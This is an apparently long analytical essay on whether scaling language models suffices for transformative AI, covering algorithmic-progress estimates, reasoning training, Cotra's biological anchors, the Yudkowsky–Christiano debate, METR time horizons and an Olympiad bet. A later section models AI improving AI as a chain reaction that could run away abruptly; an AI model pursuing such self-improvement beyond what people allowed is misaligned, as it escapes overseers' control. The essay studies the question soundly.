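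Catching up is easier than leading because followers know that the goal is possible and can train on the leader's outputs. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT, an early small model trained on a larger model's outputs, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of its training compute, though someone had to train the larger model first.

Individual trends in MIRI's data range from a twofold to about a 30,000-fold fall per year. A critic objected in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that inefficient models such as Grok-3 inflated the result. Removing Grok-3 and the largest Llama model reduced the average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought the method overstated progress, because newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks.

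| Study | What it measured | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extrapolated to large scale, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Patel and Han | Easy benchmarks, small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) | Scores on 38 benchmarks, leading models | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
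| MIRI | Cheapest model to reach a given score, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

The low figures mostly cover pretraining, while the high ones also include what developers do afterwards. The figures also depend on how hard the test is. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that methods look unimportant if the test is easy, because early models could have passed it with a little more compute, but look responsible for nearly everything if early models might have needed an absurd amount. Companies also keep the training compute of many leading models secret, so every analysis of those models relies on guesses.

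Anson Ho, who worked on two of these studies, has a best guess of a tenfold gain in efficiency a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He doubts that new algorithms alone could explain a gain that large. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold a year would imply a millionfold gain between two designs that do not look very different. He suspects that most of the gain comes from better data and a few methods that help at large scale.

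### Training models to reason

The largest change in method since GPT-3 came in the stages after pretraining. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, the first widely available *reasoning model*, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers.

Developers train such models with *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a problem many times, writing out its reasoning each time. A program checks the final answers, for example by comparing them with a known solution or running the model's code. Training then adjusts the parameters to make reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. This method requires problems whose answers a program can check, but nobody has to write out reasoning for the model to copy.

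The trained model can also use more compute while answering. It can generate more tokens for each question to try several approaches, detect a mistake and start again.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much extra pretraining compute would have matched the gains from reasoning training. It plots the scores of ordinary GPT models against their pretraining compute and uses the trend to make the comparison. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its compute to match o1. Across several models and three benchmarks, the estimates ranged from no gain to a hundredfold and centred on tenfold. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the cost of training.

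Epoch AI compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude to separate the effect of training from that of longer answers. It assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, and tested the newer model with extended reasoning on and off. Training and longer answers each contributed about half of the gain. But even with extended reasoning off, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one, so some of the gain credited to training came from longer answers.

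About 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning training. OpenAI reportedly found little benefit for personal writing, and reasoning models were hardly better at guessing where a photograph was taken. The gains were largest in mathematics, where a program can easily check the answer. Many benchmark tasks have such answers, so benchmarks probably overstate how much reasoning training helps with ordinary work.

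### How the returns grow

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's published charts to compare how much reasoning models gain from more reinforcement learning and from more compute at answering time. He found that matching the gain from 100 times more compute at answering time typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. *How well does RL scale*, a forum version of the analysis, gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students. OpenAI's scores on it rose from about 26% to 88% as its reinforcement learning grew 10,000-fold from the start of o1's training to o3.

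Reinforcement learning could grow by that much only because it began as a tiny share of training compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* expected that if it kept growing tenfold every few months, it would soon use as much compute as the largest training runs, and could then grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. Ord concludes that most further gains will have to come from longer answers, which take more compute to produce.

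Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the evidence on reinforcement learning is limited and that the cost of any given level of ability falls quickly. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that models use more tokens partly because people now give them larger tasks. A week's work should cost more than an hour's. On that reading, rising costs do not show that progress depends on unsustainable spending by developers.

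Researchers also disagree about whether the returns have a ceiling. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that success rates follow an S-shaped curve:

*R* = *R*<sub>0</sub> + (*A* − *R*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (*C*<sub>mid</sub>/*C*)<sup>*B*</sup>)

*R* is the success rate after *C* units of compute, *R*<sub>0</sub> is the starting rate and *A* is the ceiling. *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model achieves half of the possible gain, and *B* sets the steepness. Suppose success starts at 20%, the ceiling is 80% and *B* is 1. At *C*<sub>mid</sub>, the model succeeds 50% of the time. A hundred times more compute raises that to 79.4%, and another hundredfold increase adds about 0.6 percentage points.

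*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the plateau normally appears only late in training, after more compute than most researchers can afford. Before then, a straight line that adds the same number of points for every tenfold increase in compute fits the results about as well as a curve that levels off. The paper's forecasts for a doubling of compute held up well in mathematics, but less well in programming and planning. Such forecasts are little help with a hundredfold increase, where the two curves predict completely different results.

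### A key insight or one more ingredient?

Reasoning training is the best recent candidate for the kind of discovery Yudkowsky had in mind. A developer who had only enlarged models would have ended up with something like GPT-4.5. On the scale built by Ho, Denain and colleagues, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, below both the largest version of o1 at 2.28 and even the small o1-mini at 2.16. Models without reasoning training were improving slowly on hard mathematics, and nobody knows whether any affordable amount of pretraining would have let them catch up with reasoning models.

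Progress also sped up at about the time reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* finds that leading models gained about 8 points a year on Epoch's capability index before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. But April was five months before o1 appeared, so reasoning models cannot have started the acceleration by themselves. The method that Ho, Denain and colleagues used to reach a similar result also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none.

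There are good reasons to see reasoning training as an ordinary ingredient instead. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* describes it as continuous with earlier innovations. Large models already did better on maths problems in 2022 when they wrote out their steps, so the new training improved a method that already worked. Rivals such as DeepSeek produced comparable models within months. And a gain equivalent to ten times the compute corresponds to a model only about three times as large. Christiano compared new ideas in deep learning to modest increases of this kind.

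Reinforcement learning also depends on scale. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that it began to work partly because pretrained models had become good enough to earn some reward from the start. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at each problem. If each attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of success, the model has a 47% chance of finding at least one correct answer to learn from. If each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance, that falls to 0.06%, and training has almost nothing to reinforce. Steady improvement in pretraining can therefore make a previously unsuccessful method start to work.

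Experiments suggest that model size is still useful when reinforcement learning follows pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained models on human chess games and then improved them by reinforcement learning. The level they could reach depended partly on the pretrained model, and the amount of pretraining data affected how fast they learned. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size for reinforcement learning grows as a power law with the available compute. Neither result shows that a hundredfold increase in size would be the best use of that compute.

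Reasoning training therefore counts against the pure form of the hundredfold argument, since it did not come from enlarging models. But it supports Yudkowsky's view less than the transformer did, because its gains were large in some fields and absent in others, and because it needed models that years of scaling had already made capable.

### Why there may be no correct percentage

In the example at the start, compute got two-thirds of the credit because the new method was worth a tenfold increase in compute at every scale. Now suppose the new method scores the same 40 points as the old one with one unit of compute, but gains 15 points instead of 10 for every tenfold increase. With 100 units it again scores 70.

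If the developer adds compute first, the score rises from 40 to 60, and changing the method then adds 10 points, so compute gets two-thirds of the credit. If the developer changes the method first, the score stays at 40, and the extra compute then adds 30 points. Compute now gets all the credit, although the two changes and the final score are the same. The Shapley value averages the two shares and gives compute 83% of the credit, but this is a convention for sharing credit, not a measurement of how much each change mattered on its own.

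Evidence from Gundlach and colleagues suggests that the transformer was a method of this second kind. They also show how much the answer depends on the comparison, using a series of ever larger modern models that all share the same design, with no new inventions between them. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, because the older design falls further behind as compute increases, but it does not grow at all when measured against ordinary transformers.

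Some advances can't be meaningfully converted into an equivalent amount of compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that not every improvement can be expressed as a gain in efficiency. If an old method could never learn a task, the equivalent compute is infinite. Even a finite amount can be impossible to use in practice, as Epoch AI acknowledges, because there isn't enough text for that much pretraining.

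Compute also helps researchers find better methods. A comment on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most innovations would never have happened without cheaper computation, because researchers found them by trial and error. Gundlach's group adds that some good ideas look unimpressive in small experiments, so a lab short of chips might reject them. Even an accurate count of how much compute each method saved would leave out compute's role in finding it.

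### Do present methods lack something essential?

Ilya Sutskever, who helped lead OpenAI when it built GPT-3, told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that a hundred times more scale would certainly make a difference, but that he did not believe it would transform everything. He called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research, now with very large computers. He thought the main problem was that models generalise far worse than people.

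Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2025 that nobody would reach human-level AI just by enlarging language models. He wants systems that learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video, and use that knowledge to plan. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took GPT-5's reception in August 2025 as evidence that scaling had reached its limits. He has long argued that neural networks fail on problems unlike those in their training data and need to be combined with explicit symbolic reasoning.

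Models have improved a lot since those statements, so specific failures from 2025 are poor evidence now. The claim about generalisation is harder to dismiss, because reasoning training helps most where developers can supply many similar problems with answers that a program can check. Gundlach's results also partly support the sceptics. If a few design changes produced most of the past gains, future progress may depend on finding another such change.

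Others think scaling has only paused. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, wrote that pretraining "isn't dead, it's just waiting for reasoning to catch up", the publication Transformer reported in 2025. He expected companies to return to pretraining once further gains from reasoning training cost as much as gains from pretraining. Rohan Pandey, a former OpenAI researcher, complained that people had declared pretraining finished before anyone had built the data centres needed to use a hundred times GPT-4's compute.

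Pandey is right that nobody had yet run that test. But a company that spends so much will also use its newest data, design and reasoning training. The result could show that the combination works, but not that scale was responsible unless the company also trains a much smaller model the same way and publishes the comparison.

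## Where would the threshold lie, and has it been crossed?

Even if progress needs new methods as well as scale, there may be a size beyond which models that use those methods transform the world. Some forecasters have tried to estimate that size from the human brain, and others from the test scores of smaller models. Another approach is to set size aside and define the threshold by what a system can do, such as learning any task or improving its own successors.

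### Estimates from the brain

The best-known estimate comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), where "TAI" stands for transformative AI. Cotra estimated the computation needed to train a single model that would be transformative if many copies of it were running. She used the human brain as a guide because it is the only existing example of general intelligence.

She started with the computation the model performs while running, and guessed 10<sup>16</sup> operations per *subjective second*, the time in which the model processes as much as a person does in one second. This is ten times her central estimate for the brain, because she expected artificial designs to be cruder.

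She then converted operations into parameters. In typical networks, each parameter is used in 1 to 100 operations per run. A model working at human speed would run between 0.1 and 10 times a second. For example, people speak about 2.5 words a second, and their fastest reactions take about a tenth of a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second, so a model performing 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second would have between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> parameters. Her central estimate, 3 × 10<sup>14</sup>, is close to the number of synapses in a human brain.

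| Cotra's estimate | Parameters | Multiple of GPT-3's size | Hundredfold steps from GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end | 10<sup>13</sup> | 57 | 0.9 |
| Centre | 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 1,700 | 1.6 |
| High end | 10<sup>17</sup> | 570,000 | 2.9 |

These figures appear to fit the hundredfold argument, since two hundredfold steps from GPT-3 would pass the central estimate and three would pass the high end. Musk announced 6 trillion parameters for Grok-5, which is within a factor of two of the low end and one-fiftieth of the central estimate.

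But in Cotra's model, a network of the right size also needs enough training, and how much depends on its *effective horizon length*, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. A single token is enough for predicting text, while learning to run a company might require years. Cotra considered anything from one subjective second to several years plausible, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. A horizon a million times longer means training takes a million times more compute, even if the model stays the same size.

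She thought short horizons would be enough for much useful work, probably more than 5% of what people are paid to do. In her example, a developer would build a customer service model by training it on internet text, fine-tuning it on call transcripts, and then improving it using people's ratings of its answers. Companies later built general chatbots in much the same way. She argued that a transformative model might need longer horizons because natural selection shaped human abilities over whole generations.

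Cotra combined several guesses about training compute, which Epoch AI summarises. All of them assume the algorithms of 2020.

| Assumption about what training takes | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| As much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| A brain-sized network with a short horizon (up to about 17 minutes) | 10<sup>32</sup> | 15% |
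| The same with a medium horizon (up to about 12 days) | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| The same with a long horizon (up to about 32 years) | 10<sup>37</sup> | 20% |
| As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with a long horizon | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| As much computation as all nervous systems performed during evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

The genome estimate complicates the search for a threshold in parameters. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, each worth two bits, for a total of roughly 750 million bytes. A model with one parameter per byte would be half the size of GPT-2. So Cotra gave a 10% weight to the possibility that a model smaller than GPT-2 could transform the world if trained in the right way for long enough.

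She also pointed out that the ratio of computation to parameters is only a convention of current designs. The chess computer Deep Blue did an enormous amount of calculation with very few learned parameters, while mixture-of-experts models use only a small share of their parameters at a time.

### Estimates from test scores

A forecaster can also estimate the size from the eight GPT-3 models. This involves plotting their benchmark scores against their loss, extending the curve until the scores approach their maximum, and using Kaplan's power law to find how large a model would have that loss. This gives about 10<sup>15</sup> parameters, some 5,700 times GPT-3's size and only about three times Cotra's central estimate.

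The agreement is interesting because this method uses no information about brains, but it is weaker support than it seems because either figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The scores had not yet started to level off, so the data could not show where they would. Even a perfect score would not have meant that a model was transformative, because the tests covered skills such as translation, reading comprehension and common sense, but not long-term planning or new scientific ideas.

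Later models did well on most of those tests with a few trillion parameters or fewer. The extrapolation therefore seems to have overestimated the required size by a factor of several hundred, probably because it assumed that developers would keep training models as they did in 2020.

Gwern's guesses were lower. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he estimated from the graphs that models would solve many benchmarks by the time they reached 10 trillion parameters, including WinoGrande, which tests whether a model knows what a pronoun refers to. He also suggested sarcastically that critics would think "human-like performance in many domains" too trivial to justify the expense of making GPT-3 a hundred times larger. He put the cost at up to 1% of the Manhattan Project's, or roughly $230 million. These guesses have held up better than the formal extrapolation. But Gwern did not claim to know where a threshold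 lay, and he asked in the same essay how anyone could predict which abilities would emerge when.

### Why Yudkowsky rejects these figures

When Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed Cotra's estimate in 2021, Yudkowsky accepted that GPT-3 was some evidence for the view that scale would work. Dario Amodei, who had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, had made something like an advance prediction of it. But Yudkowsky still wasn't persuaded that a GPT with 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters, trained on 10<sup>13</sup> samples, would perform as well as a human.

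He compared the estimate to predicting how much electricity an AI will use from how much energy a person uses. Nobody would do this, because we know in detail how bodies and chips use energy, and the two processes have almost nothing in common. We know much less about how brains or future AI systems produce intelligence. In his view, the comparison of computation looks sensible only because of that ignorance, and it would look worse if we learned more about either one.

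In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) makes the case through an imaginary conversation with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second and predicted human-level AI for about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach that speed. Yudkowsky grants that the hardware forecast was nearly right, but argues that the date also depends on how much people know about building minds and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph for the hardware but nothing similar for the other two factors.

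Yudkowsky's Moravec defends himself by saying that even two tenfold errors would shift the date by only about seven years. That is a good defence against small errors, but the same arithmetic gives a delay of 21 years if the true requirement is a million times larger, and the delay is permanent if the design can't work at any size.

The brain doesn't set a minimum either. Yudkowsky notes that neurons usually fire no more than about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do a huge number of things in parallel that a fast chip could do more efficiently in sequence. He also says the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the physical minimum for its computation. He is confident that someone who really understood intelligence could match a human mind with less computation than a brain uses. If he is right, the threshold would fall as knowledge improves, and no single parameter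 count could mark it.

This is a good objection to treating 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> as a target, but it is weaker against a more modest use of the number, which Epoch AI describes. Training one gigantic model is an unusually crude way to build transformative AI, and better ideas would only make it arrive sooner, so the date when somebody can afford to train such a model might serve as a rough upper bound on the arrival date. Even this use assumes that the crude method would eventually work, which Yudkowsky doubts.

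### How the forecast fared

Cotra combined her estimates with forecasts of spending, chip prices and improvements in algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, this gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and a nearly 80% chance by the end of the century.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, Alexander considers the forecast's date in the 2050s no longer plausible. He attributes the error mainly to Cotra's estimate that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch AI's estimate, which John Crox used in a 2025 assessment of a later version of the model, is 200%. Cotra had admitted that she spent the least time on this part of the forecast. She relied mostly on one study of image recognition and assumed slower progress than it had found.

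The effect is large because the error compounds. Alexander says the forecast had *effective* compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computation, growing 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. He puts the gap between GPT-3 and human-level AI in Cotra's model at about twelve factors of ten. Closing that gap takes about 22 years at the forecast rate and less than 12 at the actual rate. When Crox put the newer figures into the model, it gave a date of 2030.

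The same figures can be used to place today's models roughly on Cotra's scale, which measures computation with 2020 algorithms. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and six years of 10.7-fold growth brings that to about 5 × 10<sup>29</sup>. This is 50 times more than the estimate based on a human lifetime, and 200 times less than the lowest of the three estimates for brain-sized networks, 10<sup>32</sup>. The result is very uncertain because estimates of algorithmic progress vary so much. Progress of 1.57-fold a year, as Patel and Han found, would put today's models at about 10<sup>28</sup>, and the sixfold rate from Epoch AI's benchmark study would put them at 3 × 10<sup>31</sup>. Both are below 10<sup>32</sup>, so if Cotra's central estimates are right, developers have not reached the threshold for brain-sized networks, but they could reach the lowest of the three within a few years.

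Alexander seems generous in being impressed that correcting one or two numbers would have made Cotra's forecast look so good. The correction changes how quickly developers approach the threshold, but it does not show that she put the threshold in the right place. Alexander says her estimates match how far AI "subjectively feels like it still has to go", and that 2030 matches current opinion. Neither match is an independent check, because current opinion could be wrong.

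David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of the review, found a more specific weakness, which Alexander passed on in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had to estimate how much less efficient the algorithms of 2020 were than the brain. She did this partly by comparing other machines with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later. They are therefore very weak evidence of how good transformers were in 2020.

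Yudkowsky had also expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander concludes in Astral Codex Ten that this has not happened. He noticed a change in the trend in 2024, when models began to use much more computation while answering, but did not think it was the kind of insight Yudkowsky had in mind. He does credit Yudkowsky with expecting AI well before 2050, which Yudkowsky did because he thought either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would look for something better.

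When Ngo objected in 2021 that neural networks could hardly use extra computation while running, Yudkowsky answered that such designs would likely need better versions, and that somebody would plausibly invent them before scaling produced general intelligence. Reasoning models are a better version in this sense, because they can use extra computation while running. But they are still transformers, so they support his expectation of further invention more than his belief that GPT-like designs are a dead end.

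### The ability to learn any task

The threshold may be general intelligence. People can learn to farm, sail or do chemistry, but making a calculator faster doesn't give it new abilities. If a system could learn any task people can, its developers would no longer have to prepare it for each new job, which could abruptly change its economic value.

Ngo and Yudkowsky tried to turn this idea into a prediction. Ngo argued that AI would become better at research than people of well below average ability before it became generally intelligent. Those people are themselves generally intelligent, with brains very like Einstein's. If narrow AI could surpass them but never match the best scientists, its limit would have to fall within the small range between the two groups, which would be a strange coincidence. He concluded that narrow AI might well reach the level of the best scientists.

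Yudkowsky replied that the limit probably lies below both. He suspected that a system trained like GPT-3, without much general intelligence, would never do science as well as even the less able people in Ngo's example. Ngo called this a strong prediction. As a test, Ngo suggested seeing whether a future GPT could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky said this would prove little if the model was repeating arguments it had read, and asked whether it would make good points that no professor had made. His own example of real ability was inventing a handaxe without having seen one.

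These answers make his position hard to test, as Ngo complained, because a model can get much better at every existing exam without providing evidence against it. Original work in mathematics is a fairer test, since a proof is either valid or not and a new problem has no published answer to copy. Models have made enough progress there that it is hard to describe them as only rearranging sentences. That progress doesn't show whether they can learn any job from experience, as a new employee does.

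Yudkowsky predicted that it would be "quite weird" to spend a long time with AI that talks like a human and is ambitious enough to run its own companies, but is not much good at science. Humanlike conversation has been widely available since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. AI systems that set up and run companies on their own initiative have not become common, so only the first of his two conditions has been met.

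### AI that improves AI

The other functional threshold is the point where AI improves AI fast enough for the process to sustain itself. Yudkowsky compares this to the Chicago pile and its multiplication factor, *k*.

In the AI version, suppose an improvement of size 1 helps researchers and their machines find a further improvement of size *k*, which leads to another of size *k*<sup>2</sup>, and so on. If *k* is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − *k*), as it was for neutrons. The total is twice the original improvement when *k* is 0.5, and ten times when *k* is 0.9. If *k* is above 1, each improvement is larger than the one before, and progress accelerates until something lowers *k*.

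Christiano's reply is that AI which is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI which is excellent at it. People should therefore see research speed up a little, then a lot, before it runs away. The model partly supports him. Suppose *k* rises by 0.1 a year, starting from 0.1:

| Year | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
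| Total gain from an improvement of size 1 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2 | 3.3 | 5 | 10 | no limit |

This case gives plenty of warning, since every improvement is already worth twice as much by the fifth year. But most of the change comes at the end. Anyone extrapolating from the first five years would expect a gain of about 3 in the tenth year. A steady rise in *k* can therefore still produce a very abrupt finish, which is what Yudkowsky fears.

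The comparison with a nuclear reaction has a serious weakness. Above the threshold, how fast improvements grow depends on how far *k* is above it and how long each cycle takes. Neutrons go through many generations in a second. If a cycle of AI research takes six months and *k* is 1.02, improvements take 35 cycles, or more than 17 years, to double in size. An explosion needs a much higher *k* or much shorter cycles. Training runs, experiments and the supply of chips limit how short a cycle can be.

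*k* is also unlikely to stay constant. Uranium nuclei are all alike, but researchers normally find the easiest improvements first, which lowers *k* over time, while better AI raises it. Nobody knows which effect is stronger, and a reaction could start and then die out. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of Cotra's model included self-improvement, which according to Astral Codex Ten moved its median date from 2053 to 2043. Crox's updated figures brought that date forward another 13 years, to 2030.

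Parameter count is not a variable in this model. A larger language model might raise *k* above 1, but so might better training, cheaper chips or a program that lets many copies of a language model work together.

### Measurements up to autumn 2026

If AI had already crossed a threshold, measures of its ability should show a break in trend. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, shows no such break in the past two years. Epoch AI (September 2026) reports in "GPT-6 Astra" that the index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 15 points a year seen since the trend steepened in 2024. This steady rise counts against a large and rapidly growing contribution by AI to its own development so far, although AI's help might be offsetting the growing difficulty of further progress.

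METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) reports horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. By its figures, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates of the recent doubling time are nearer four months.

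As late as February 2026, Alexander wrote that models were about to reach a time horizon of one day. METR (May 2026), in "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models", put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. Whether progress has since sped up or slowed down would matter most at this point, but this measure can't show it.

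METR's time horizon also differs from Cotra's effective horizon, although Alexander uses one to judge the other. The effective horizon is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change during training has helped, whereas the time horizon is how long a person would need to do the finished model's task. Pretraining gives a model feedback on every token, and models that start this way can now do work that takes a person many hours. If anything, this suggests that long tasks don't always need the very long training horizons behind Cotra's higher compute estimates.

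Astral Codex Ten cites a guess by the forecasting group AI Futures that serious self-improvement needs a time horizon of between a few weeks and a few months. Three working weeks are 120 hours, almost three doublings from 16 hours. At four months per doubling, reaching that horizon would take about a year from the Mythos evaluation in March 2026. Reaching three working months would take about 20 months. Both estimates assume that the trend continues and that METR's tidy tasks resemble real research. Alexander also warns that the required horizon could be quite different on METR's scale.

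AI progress in hacking may have been faster than the trend. In "How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?" (May 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute found that recent models did better on its tasks than earlier progress had implied. Reasoning training helps most on tasks like hacking, where a computer can check whether an attempt worked, so faster progress here is poor evidence that ability is accelerating everywhere.

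Anthropic has measured how much Claude, its own product, contributes to its AI research. It stated in "When AI builds itself" (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems in May 2026. It reported in a September post on the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the September figures.

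Anthropic's way of counting may partly explain why the share of work led by Claude rose from 1% to 26% in six months, an increase that looks like the start of a chain reaction. A task counts as "led by Claude" once the model passes some level of independence, so a gradual improvement can move many tasks into that category at about the same time. The share also doesn't measure speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, a project made up of successive tasks would finish only 1.35 times as fast. To estimate *k*, researchers would have to know how much sooner the next model arrives because of the current one's help.

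### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed on one test. In late 2021 they each estimated the probability that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students, by 2025. The AI had to exist before the contest and work within the normal time limits. Christiano's probability was below 8%, and Yudkowsky's was above 16%.

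Yudkowsky won. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that its language model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, just enough for gold. The contest's graders marked DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI had former medallists mark its model's answers.

The result should make people take Yudkowsky's view only a little more seriously. He had thought gold about twice as likely as Christiano did, so the result doubles the odds in his favour. Somebody who previously gave him a one in three chance of being right would now give him one in two. If no AI had won gold, the odds in his favour would have fallen by about 9%.

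The bet also tested the speed of progress in mathematics more than its smoothness. In 2024 a DeepMind system had scored 28 points, one short of gold that year, although people had to translate the problems for it and some took it up to three days. A slightly weaker system came a year before the one that won gold, as Christiano's general view would lead us to expect. He underestimated how fast a steady trend would move. Both men had thought gold unlikely, and winning it did not transform anything.

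### What each view expects next

If Christiano is right, AI will visibly speed up AI research well before the speedup becomes explosive. Companies would first develop new models perhaps 50% faster than they otherwise would, and later twice as fast, while revenue climbs through hundreds of billions of dollars. He also expects world output to double in four years before growth becomes explosive, and it is still growing far too slowly to do that.

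People who think scale produces sudden gains, as Gwern roughly does, would expect the next very large increase in pretraining to bring some important ability that nobody had named in advance. If a model with ten or a hundred times more pretraining compute did only slightly better on familiar tests, that would be strong evidence against this view, especially if its developer had used current methods.

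Yudkowsky expects much less warning. He told Ngo that before AI becomes powerful enough to bypass the human economy, companies will build industries that are "mostly human plus one thing" that AI does. He expects them to take the profits and attempt nothing more ambitious, so economic output will hardly change. The clearest sign that he was right would be a new kind of system that outperforms the largest language models while using far less computation.
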